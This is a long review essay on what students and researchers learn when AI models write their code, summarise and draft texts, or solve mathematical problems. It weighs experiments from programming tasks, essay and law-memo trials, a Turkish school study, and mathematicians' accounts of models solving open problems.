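Someone using a chat assistant still has to put the code into their own program, and may read some of it while doing so. An agent edits the program directly. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn less with agents than with chat assistants, but they did not test agents.

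In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral students, build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. All the students had help from GPT-4.1. One group used an agent that changed the code for them, and they could accept or reject each edit. The other group used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves.

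The agent users built more accurate games in less time. They then scored more than 0.80 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for. The gap held for three of the four types of question, but not for questions about how the page would behave if somebody changed the code, which arguably demand the most reasoning.

Everybody then had to add features to their game with only the restricted chatbot to help. Any practical harm from the agent users' poor understanding should have appeared here, but they did slightly better than the others, having started from better code. Balepur and colleagues report that the order reverses once they control for the quality of the first version, but this adjustment has the same weakness as the one Lehmann and colleagues made, because the agent had helped determine that quality.

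The clearest result is that students who knew more about web programming beforehand built better games with a chatbot, but prior knowledge made no detectable difference among agent users. Novices who used the agent built games as accurate as those of experts who used it. Prior knowledge still predicted how well students in both groups understood their code. Like Bob's supervisor, a teacher marking only the agent users' games could not have told who understood the code.

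Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding one's code from learning a skill. A student who can't remember what is in the game may know as much JavaScript as before, or even more. Their experiment therefore shows that students can produce code without knowing it well, but leaves open whether they would become worse programmers. Most of the students preferred the agent, even though they reported understanding less.

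### Years of practice on Codeforces

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces over a period of years. On this website, people practise programming puzzles and enter contests that give them a rating, as in chess. Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao looks for signs of AI use in people's practice.

Someone solving a puzzle without a model often submits a program, sees it fail, finds the bug and tries again. Someone who submits a model's answer is more likely to pass the first time, but if the program fails, they may be unable to fix code they didn't write. Yao combines three measures into an "AI-prompt signature": more puzzles solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved puzzle, and fewer retries within half an hour of a failure.

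After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users with a stronger signature improved less. Those with a signature one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points on average, compared with an average gain of 300. Yao found no clear link between signature strength and improvement among users who had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both competitions hold supervised finals without AI, and contestants must qualify for them in earlier rounds.

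Within the ICPC, the link was reversed for people who had entered competitive programming since mid-2021, when AI coding tools were becoming available. Those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature belonged to teams with higher scores. The effect was small, about 0.16 of a problem per standard deviation, compared with an average of 4.8 problems solved by these teams. Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds eliminate people who let AI practise for them, while those who remain use it to practise more effectively. The same signature would then reflect different uses of AI in each group.

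The evidence for this explanation is thin, although it is appealing and fits the distinction between substitute and complement use. Nobody observed any AI use, and a careful programmer who tests everything before submitting would show much the same signature. Yao checked whether the signature merely reflects skill, and found that before AI arrived, better programmers showed it slightly less. But practice did not shift abruptly when ChatGPT came out. The difference between older and newer users was also largest on fairly hard puzzles, where AI was less likely to help, and absent on the easiest.

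The apparent reversal also compares different measures. Yao relates ordinary users' rating gains to the strength of their signature, but relates ICPC contestants' scores to how much their signature had changed. Among ordinary users, a change in the signature predicted nothing. The ICPC result comes from only 67 recent entrants, whose scores belong to teams of three, and is borderline by itself (p = 0.055), although the contrast with people who started before AI is somewhat clearer (p = 0.028). The absence of a link among finalists also depends on which users are included. When Yao added less active users, a stronger signature predicted smaller gains among finalists too.

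Even at face value, the loss among ordinary users is only about 6% of the average gain, but ratings could understate the loss of skill. They measure people against each other, so they wouldn't change if everyone got worse by the same amount. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, and the site doesn't enforce its 2024 rule against using AI in them, so some ratings may reflect help from AI.

### From an hour of chat to years of agents

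The laboratory experiments support premise 2 for a single task. People who let a model write code often know less about that code afterwards, and this can happen even to experienced programmers. Research students who delegate an analysis will probably know less about it than if they had done it themselves, unless they deliberately work to understand it.

It is much harder to say whether such losses add up over a doctorate. A student who uses the same library every week might eventually learn it, or might delegate the work to a model every time. The participants in these studies also had little reason to remember what they had done, but a doctoral student has to defend the analysis to a supervisor, reuse the code in the next project, and explain it to a referee a year later. These demands could force students to learn what they skipped, although Bob's agent could help him with most of them.

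A quiz on Trio also doesn't measure what people learn by directing an agent. Someone who spends three years specifying tasks, dividing up work and comparing outputs presumably gets better at it, and that could be a good trade if coding becomes less worth learning. None of these experiments measured such skills. They didn't measure research judgement either, except perhaps through the debugging questions, which test whether people can see that something is wrong and find out why. The gap was largest on those questions, and Shen and Tamkin consider debugging essential for people who have to supervise AI-written code.

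The models in these experiments, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, are now old, and better ones could change the results in either direction. The student whose ChatGPT tutor went in circles would probably get useful hints today, so complement use may teach more than it did. But someone who delegates everything would probably hit even fewer errors than Shen and Tamkin's participants did, and so have even fewer chances to learn what "await" does.

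## What do people learn when a model does the reading and writing?

Bob's agent also summarised the papers he should have read and wrote the one he published. Experiments on reading and writing with AI disagree more than those on programming. In one, students who prepared a talk with ChatGPT did worse on a test six weeks later than students who prepared without it. In another, students who could use ChatGPT to study a technical topic did better than those who couldn't, and most of the advantage remained after a week. Differences in study time probably explain a good part of this. None of the researchers directly measured whether people could find a flaw in a paper or in their own argument, and that ability is much of what a doctoral student needs from close reading and drafting.

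### What a summary leaves out

A summary of a paper keeps the result and drops most of the reasons for believing it. A student who reads the whole paper has to work out why each step follows, which assumptions the result depends on, and whether the plots look the way the text describes them. Karamanis's student loses two weeks to a sign convention. Most summaries would omit that detail because it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the result, though it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the equation.

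Students also learn by finding papers themselves. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes how an ordinary web search requires a learner to choose keywords, inspect the results, open pages and compare them. This takes more time and effort than asking a model, but it gives learners practice at telling good sources from bad ones. A model's answer that combines several papers can also hide disagreements between them. If one paper reports an effect and another doesn't, a student who reads both has to ask what the two teams did differently, and that question sometimes leads to a project.

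Summaries are still useful for deciding what to read. Researchers have always read many more abstracts than papers, and a student who skims forty summaries to pick four papers for close reading has probably used the time well. But the student learns less if they rely on summaries of those four papers instead of reading them.

### What drafting exposes

Researchers who write their own drafts can find faults in their reasoning that they might miss by thinking alone. A student may feel sure that her measurement agrees with a theory and therefore supports it. When she writes "therefore", she commits herself to a more specific claim, that the agreement would have been unlikely if the theory were wrong. She may then notice that a rival theory predicts the same number. She makes many small commitments like this one as she drafts, because she has to put her claims in order and say how each is connected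 to the next.

A model given the same notes will usually write a fluent "therefore" where the reasoning has a gap. The student can still catch the mistake, but she has to find it in a paragraph that reads smoothly, whereas writing the paragraph herself might have stopped her at the gap. Requarth's experience with his aims page is an example of this difference between generating an answer and recognising one.

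The argument doesn't apply to all writing. Listing instrument settings in a methods section exposes few faults in reasoning, and a student working in a second language may spend most of her effort on the English. A direct test would give people notes with a hidden flaw, have half of them write a draft and the other half read a generated one, and compare how many in each group notice the flaw. The experiments below test the argument less directly.

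### Summaries compared with web search

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic either from a language model's synthesis or from an ordinary web search. Melumad and Yun conclude that the synthesis tends to produce shallower knowledge, even when both sources contain the same core facts. They think people learn by finding and combining sources, which the model does for them.

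Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 independent evaluators judged it without knowing where it came from. The evaluators found advice written after using a model less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice written after a web search, and they were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*, 2025).

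Advice is an indirect measure of knowledge, because people may know more than they bother to write down. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to make an effort. Some of the other evidence comes from participants' reports of how much they learned, which are unreliable. The evidence is somewhat stronger because these reports agree with the evaluators' ratings.

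*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an older experiment with a similar result. In it, people who researched a question with ChatGPT reported less mental load than people who used a search engine, but engaged less deeply with the research.

### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, measured knowledge more directly and after a much longer delay. He gave 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. A randomly chosen half used ChatGPT, and the others used course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search. About 45 days later, he invited everyone to a session and gave those who came an unannounced test of 20 multiple-choice questions, meant to test understanding rather than memory for definitions. The 43 ChatGPT users who came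 averaged 57.5%, and the 42 other students averaged 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

The ChatGPT users also reported studying much less, 3.2 hours against 5.8 for the other students. When Barcaui adjusts for this, the gap in scores shrinks from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. But the adjusted figure is for a student who studied for about 4.5 hours, more than most ChatGPT users and less than most of the others, so it relies on rather few students. It is safer to conclude that ChatGPT and the shorter study time that came with it together lowered scores. This combined effect may also be more useful for a supervisor to know, since saving time is a large part of why students use AI.

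Barcaui's data can't show that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, as he also claims, because he didn't test anyone straight after the talks. He drew his forgetting curves with both groups starting at 100%. Bergh and colleagues tested their programming students twice and found about the same gap both times.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Almost 30% of the students never took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided AI. If some of them used it and it does reduce learning, the true gap is larger. Each student prepared one topic but the test covered all the topics, so some questions may have measured what students learned from their classmates' talks.

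### Better essays without more knowledge

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 117 participants in which ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned, how well they could apply it elsewhere, or how motivated they were. Activity logs showed that people with ChatGPT monitored their own work less, which the researchers call "metacognitive laziness". The ChatGPT users did not measurably learn less, so this is weaker evidence against delegation than the term suggests.

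*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of AI and essay writing, recorded electrical brain signals from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote short essays. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third had no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a statistical measure of how strongly the signals from different parts of the brain are linked. They also had trouble quoting from the essays they had just written.

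After three essays, 18 participants returned and switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote alone showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written alone from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues call this kind of lasting disadvantage "cognitive debt".

In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object to how the researchers counted connections. A connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. The paper is also inconsistent about which group quoted better after the switch.

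The results for search-engine users also count against the idea of cognitive debt. Stanković and colleagues point out that there was no significant difference between how well this group and the people without tools could quote their essays. If people lose more by handing more to a tool, the search-engine users should have done worse. Stanković and colleagues add that reciting one sentence is weak evidence of understanding. Kosmyna's team also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers.

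Kosmyna warns against reading too much into the results. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, she said that more connectivity is not necessarily good, since it can mean deeper engagement but also inefficient thinking or overload. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, noted that the fourth essay repeated an earlier topic, which may have made different demands on the writers. He would also have expected the people who switched to ChatGPT to show less connectivity than before, but they showed more. The difficulty with quoting is easier to believe but unsurprising, because people remember sentences badly if they did not compose them. Bergh's students similarly forgot code that ChatGPT had written.

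### A trial in which AI helped

The best evidence that AI can help people learn from reading and writing is *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In supervised computer labs, 211 Middlebury College undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic they were assigned (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. All of them got a short introductory text and could search the web. A randomly chosen group could also use AI, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) already open on the screen.

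All the students then answered five questions without help. About a week later, they answered ten new questions and wrote a second essay, also without help. On the first test, students who had not been allowed AI averaged 56.3%, and those who had been allowed it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later the difference was 5.1 points. Both gaps equal 0.27 standard deviations, because scores varied less on the longer test. Only about two-thirds of the students who were allowed AI used it, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that those who did gained about 10 points on the first test.

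Cheating could account for up to a third of the AI group's first gain, since students in that group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during that test. It is a less likely explanation for the later gain, because looking up an answer in the first session would hardly help with different questions a week later.

In this experiment, having AI did not change how long students worked, but it changed how they spent that time. Students without it spent 53% of their time on writing and note-taking. Those with it delegated some of the writing, and spent about five percentage points less of their time on these tasks and about four points more on reading and searching.

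The second essays partly test whether students lose anything by drafting less. Graders who did not know each student's group gave the AI group higher marks for clarity (0.30 SD) and relevance to the question (0.26 SD). The AI group also scored slightly higher on accuracy, use of evidence and organisation, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs. About half of the students who used ChatGPT mainly had it explain things or otherwise work with them, while about a third had it do the work. The second group's first essays were much better than those of students without AI (0.54 SD), but the advantage was gone on a second essay a week later (0.02 SD). Contractor and Reyes take this as a sign that handing over the writing did not build skill. That seems right, but the students without AI had written their own first essays, and the delegators'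 second essays were about as good as theirs, so skipping one draft did not visibly hurt the delegators.

On the later knowledge test, students who had worked with ChatGPT scored 0.29 SD higher than the group without AI, and students who had delegated to it scored 0.19 SD higher. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, and the students chose how to use the tool, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that explanations teach more than finished text. The students with the lowest grades or admissions-test scores gained almost nothing from AI access, which fits Lehmann and colleagues' finding that weaker students benefited less.

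Contractor and Reyes also compare their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, and report an average gain of 0.18 SD on unaided tests. The 13 do not include Shen and Tamkin's experiment or Barcaui's. Both found large losses, so including them would presumably lower the average.

### Law students and a packet of cases

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026) found that AI did not harm law students' understanding, although they had predicted it would. About 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota wrote a memo synthesising the law from a packet of materials, and a randomly chosen group used AI for it. All the students then worked without AI to answer closed-book multiple-choice questions about that law and write a second memo applying it to a set of facts. Finally, they all used AI to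 revise the second memo.

AI improved students' first memos by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and students who used it finished sooner. When neither group had AI, the students who had used it earlier did no worse than the others on closed-book questions and wrote better second memos.

Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 that AI had given students a stronger understanding of the legal framework (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). If so, they should arguably also have done better on the closed-book questions, but the paper's abstract reports only that they did no worse. They may instead have had better notes, if they could look back at their first memos while writing the second.

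The results were less encouraging at the revision stage. When students revised their second memos with AI, weak memos improved but strong ones tended to get worse. Minnesota Law suggests that AI replaced careful thinking for the students whose memos got worse. That may explain part of the decline, but some of it would probably have happened without AI. An unusually high mark is often partly due to luck in grading, so the next version will on average score lower even if it is just as good (regression to the mean). Since everyone revised with AI, the results don't show how much of the decline it caused.

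### Why the results differ

The two main trials differ most clearly in study time. Contractor and Reyes's students worked for about 33 minutes whether or not they had AI, whereas Barcaui's ChatGPT users spent 45% less time than their classmates. Lehmann and colleagues, who also kept students in the room for a fixed period, found no average loss in learning either. Contractor and Reyes say their results show learning per unit of time, and that total learning could still fall if students use AI to finish early. But time can't explain everything, since the Minnesota students finished their first memos faster with AI and still understood the law as well as the others.

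The results also depend on what the comparison group did. At Middlebury, the students without AI had 35 minutes to learn a technical topic and write 500 words about it, so they had little time to read. The students without AI in Barcaui's study had two weeks and a library. AI will tend to look better compared with rushed work than with thorough work, and a doctoral student, who has months, could usually choose to work thoroughly.

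Whether the model explained the material or wrote the finished text seems to matter less here than it did for programming. The Minnesota students used AI on the memo itself and did well afterwards. But they had to apply the same law to a new problem almost immediately, so the first memo may have served as a worked example. Aysa Fan reviewed many of these trials and found that people tended to do better when they did more of the thinking themselves. Experimenters can't make people think while using a tool, though, and she notes that none has randomly assigned how much thinking people do.

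AI could help novices more with harder material, where a clear explanation spares them the most confusion. This would fit both results, since the topics at Middlebury were new to nearly everyone and the legal packet was presumably dense. Barcaui's data lean the other way. His ChatGPT users fell furthest behind on technical topics (0.92 SD) and less far behind on ethics and society (0.45 SD), although the difference between topics was not statistically significant.

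Finally, the two experiments tested students at different times. Contractor and Reyes's students were still ahead after a week, so they had probably learned something. If AI had only made studying feel smooth, its benefit should have faded or reversed within days, as the benefit of rereading did in Roediger and Karpicke's study. Contractor and Reyes's students might have lost their lead by day 45, when Barcaui tested his, but neither experiment tested its students at both intervals.

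## What do people learn when a model solves the problem or proves the theorem?

In most experiments on problem solving, people who could ask a model for answers did worse than others once they no longer had access to it. The loss was about 0.2 standard deviations in the two largest experiments, and a version of the model that gave hints seems to have avoided it. Students could still learn from a model's solution, as people do from worked examples. All of this evidence comes from school mathematics, reading questions and puzzles, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on research mathematics. People in that field are also arguing about a different problem, which is that models can now solve many of the easier open questions that students used to start on.

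### Practice problems in a Turkish school

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions that together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam. Every exam question closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

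The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model but was given correct solutions and common mistakes from teachers, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

On the practice problems, students without AI scored 28% on average. GPT Base raised this by 14 percentage points and GPT Tutor by 36, usually quoted as increases of 48% and 127%. On the exam, students without AI averaged 32%. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 percentage points lower, a drop of 17%, or about 0.2 SD. Shen and Tamkin measured a much larger gap among programmers. Students who had practised with GPT Tutor scored within half a percentage point of those without AI.

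Students who used GPT Tutor avoided the loss seen with GPT Base, but they learned no more than students who used a textbook, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. They believed GPT Tutor had helped them on the exam. The GPT Base students didn't notice that they had done worse.

It is less clear why GPT Base did harm. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and according to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time. Some students may therefore have learned a wrong method. Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was that students used the model as a crutch. Their evidence is that the exam loss was not detectably larger on questions where the model had made logical errors in the matching practice problem. But for problems the model always got right, they estimate a loss of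 3.5 points, which could be due to chance.

GPT Tutor doesn't settle this either, since it both withheld answers and had the correct ones. The distinction matters for predicting the effects of current models, which make few mistakes in school mathematics. Any harm from wrong answers should mostly have disappeared, while copying has become more tempting.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also stop trying. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to work on alone.

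People could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
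| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the AI sidebar could pass this test by asking it for the answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group.

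The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The two groups then lost similar numbers of people, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (0.20 SD). The difference in skipping could have been due to chance (p = 0.239). On reading comprehension, the groups differed clearly in both solving and skipping, but there were far fewer people and only one pretest question. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI made people solve fewer problems, but the evidence that it made them give up is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

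In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI, and skipped 5%. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers, but in both studies people chose how to use the tool, which weakens the comparison.

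The data also indicate directly how much that choice matters. The 37 people who had the sidebar but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Neither group got help from AI, so the sidebar can hardly explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably more able or determined to begin with, though the short pretest did not detect this, and those who asked for answers may have been less so.

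Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After seeing problems solved in seconds, they may feel that working alone takes unreasonably long. They also miss the chance to find out what they can do by themselves. Either could matter in research, where a student may be stuck for weeks and has to decide whether to continue. But people may also just have been annoyed to lose a tool halfway through a low-paid task. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. The participants had also learned fractions long ago, so the experiments are better evidence about practice and effort than about learning a new skill.

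### Charging for hints

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment using a task that people could visibly get better at. The 124 participants, all with degrees, solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object on request. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points for one group and 0.18 for another. A third group had no help.

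Cheap help did not make people less accurate afterwards, but it left them slower. In the last phase they took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for people who had paid the higher price. Between the first phase and the last, the group without help improved by 1.95 correct placements per minute, the expensive-help group by 1.66 and the cheap-help group by 1.32. This ordering is consistent with help replacing practice, but the difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups is statistically weak (p just under 0.10 on a one-sided test for a loss).

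The experiment may understate the effect of using help, since about 40% of the people who could ask for it never did. Those who asked performed worse in the final phase than those who did not, but again, people chose for themselves whether to ask. Wu and colleagues also found that the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking predicted improvement, while the number of requests did not once that share was taken into account. If that holds up, a student who tries for an hour and then asks five questions may be better off than one who asks a single question at the start.

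### Ten years of homework

Experiments can't show what students do with AI when nobody has assigned it to them. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied this using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that serves more than four million students a year. The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

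One study analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, and did not detectably change in grade 5. In a separate college placement test, time on word problems also fell when students were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. This pattern is hard to explain without AI.

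This helps answer a question left open by the experiments on reading and writing, where AI produced better results when everyone studied for the same length of time. Outside the laboratory, many students apparently use AI to finish sooner.

The evidence on learning comes from a much smaller dataset of 6,698 answers that students gave under supervision in the placement test. The odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would lower a 60% chance of success, for example, to 53%. The plausible range for the fall in the odds is 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

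The fall in scores under supervision and the rise without it could have different causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use would predict both. Students looking up answers during the test would explain the rise, and something else, such as weaker reading after the pandemic, might have made word problems harder under supervision. The study-time data and the placement data also cover different students, so nobody can check whether the students who hurried were the ones who forgot. The evidence that study time fell is convincing, but a fall in learning is plausible and much less certain.

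### How a first problem trains a mathematician

Doctoral students in mathematics eventually need to work on a problem nobody has solved, and their first has to be easy enough to give them a fair chance. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics (the mathematics of finite structures), explains where such problems came from. A paper that introduces a new quantity usually raises more questions than its author has time to think about, and some stay open only because nobody has spent a week or two on them. A beginner who solves one has proved something officially new, which Gowers says is hugely encouraging.

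One such question came from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. It concerns how many different sums you get when you take a set of *k* whole numbers and add every pair, including each number paired with itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five different sums and {0, 1, 3} gives six, which are the smallest and largest counts possible for three numbers. Nathanson proved that *k* numbers no larger than 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 can produce any count between the two extremes, and he asked whether smaller numbers would be enough.

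A student could solve the problem by taking Nathanson's proof apart. The proof builds its sets in stages, so it is hard to see what they look like. Gowers thinks that, written out, they combine powers of 2 with a run of evenly spaced numbers. The powers of 2 are useful because no two pairs of them have the same sum. But mathematicians have long known other sets with this property whose largest number grows only about as fast as *k*<sup>2</sup>. (When *k* is 20, 2<sup>*k*</sup> is about a million and *k*<sup>2</sup> is 400.) Replacing the powers of 2 with one of these sets solves the problem.

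Gowers points out that the swap is obvious only after one has redescribed the original argument. The student would learn by redescribing it, because they would have to move from checking the proof line by line to asking what each part is for. Asking that is also how mathematicians notice that a proof is wasteful or would work in another setting. This would be a worthwhile few weeks' work for a beginner, and it would end with a publishable result.

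ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the solution in 17 minutes. Gowers then asked about a harder version of the question, which involves adding more than two numbers at a time. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already shown that numbers of exponential size are enough. The model reduced this to polynomial size, which is far smaller, using an idea that Rajagopal judged original and clever. He writes that he would have been proud to find it after a week or two, and the model took less than an hour. Gowers says he contributed no mathematics and calls the result "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD".

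### When the gentle problems are gone

Gowers concludes that supervisors can no longer start a student on a gentle open problem, because a model could solve it. To contribute, the student now has to prove something that models can't. But he notes that students can use models too, so they only have to find what a model would not have found alone. He also says combinatorics may be unusually affected because it starts from definite questions, whereas mathematicians in other areas often explore related ideas and need a sense of which observations are interesting.

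He wrote this in May 2026 and expected it to go out of date within months. His first qualification, that models were useful collaborators but had not yet contributed game-changing ideas, has become less reassuring. Six months later, as Williams reported, Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude.

The second is doubtful too. In First Proof, a challenge described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians from various fields posed ten research-level questions, and in February AI models solved more than half of them. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, reports that on a second set of ten, at least one of four publicly available systems produced an essentially publishable solution to seven, for tens to hundreds of dollars each. But the mathematicians chose definite questions, so First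 Proof can't show whether models are good at choosing what to explore.

Solving an open problem is also weaker evidence of a person's ability than it used to be. Nature reported in 2026 that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics and has not been to university, had used ChatGPT to solve one of the problems left by Paul Erdős. A department can no longer infer much about a student's ability from the student's first theorem.

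Matt Baker, a less worried mathematician, replies that problems will not run out. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), he says his notebooks contain dozens that the public models can't solve, and that he could easily think of harder ones. This is a good answer to the claim that mathematics is finished, but it doesn't help first-year students much, because harder problems don't replace the *easy* open ones that Gowers worries will be in short supply.

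Tao has since become concerned about the supply of good open problems in general. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Tao says people are mining them "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour that somebody is working on one can set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. This would probably hurt students more than most, because they spend longer on a problem and rely on other people to suggest it.

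### Whether a solved problem can still teach

A student can still work on Nathanson's question without looking at the answer. Tao seems to favour this kind of practice. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) quotes his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians on tightly restricting AI tools in some areas, particularly education and training. Under such a rule, students would work unaided on problems a model could solve, much as children learn arithmetic without a calculator.

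Most mathematical training already uses problems with known answers, such as textbook exercises. Tarik Aougab argues for continuing this practice in *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for graduate students. He can't remember ever needing the exact solution of a differential equation in his research, but he thinks that practising such solutions helped him develop. Some students have told him that their advisers want them to stop studying in the old way and adapt completely to AI. He considers this advice as misguided as it would have been to stop teaching integration when Mathematica appeared, and he adds that an adviser knows no more than a student about how to learn mathematics alongside AI. He advises students to keep struggling with exercises, alone and with other students, while following what models can do in their field.

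The comparison with Mathematica has a limit. Mathematica would evaluate an integral for a student, but the student still had to decide which integral to evaluate. Fan observes that earlier technologies took over routine mental work, and that schools responded by teaching the higher-order work that machines couldn't do. Learners can now hand much of that higher-order work to a language model as well.

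An exercise also can't teach a student to work on an open question without knowing whether the statement is true, whether existing methods are enough, or when to give up. Once the student knows that a model proved the statement in 17 minutes, they know that it is true and that a fairly short argument exists. That may make a solved problem a better place to start, because the student is less likely to waste months. But at some point they have to practise on a problem where nobody can tell them these things, and the gentle open problems allowed them to do so at low risk.

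Students also lose a reason to do this work. It used to earn them a publication, and now they would be doing it only to learn. The Turkish students had a similar choice when they practised for an exam they knew was coming, and their most common message was still "What is the answer?" Doctoral students care more about their subject than most teenagers do, but they also have more to gain from finishing a paper early.

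Tao gives a further reason to keep some of the difficulty in reading proofs. When a human author struggled with a step, the written proof often shows it, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. Readers can see from these traces where to slow down, and Tao considers them one of the main ways a field passes on its tacit knowledge. He learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers, and reproduces a page covered in his frustrated notes. A proof that AI has polished too much may be "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao's argument is plausible, but cognitive load theory would predict that a clearer proof helps a beginner, and nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger.

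### Who is worried

Younger mathematicians have more at stake, and some of them are alarmed. Coda Story quotes Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, who wrote in August 2026, the day after OpenAI released ten new mathematical results, that language models "pose an existential threat to the mathematical community". Rajagopal had spent a summer on the work that the model improved, but his account is mostly an admiring explanation of how its idea works. Two students can't represent a generation, and both were already doing research before the models became this good.

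Baker calls himself "cautiously optimistic". He has used AI to prove theorems and, more importantly to him, to understand ideas that interest him. He expects people to keep doing mathematics for the same reason they still play chess, and he thinks universities will value teaching and clear exposition more than they did. He cautions that while AI is a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career", graduate students are particularly in peril. He quotes his colleague Josephine Yu, who is sad that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation".

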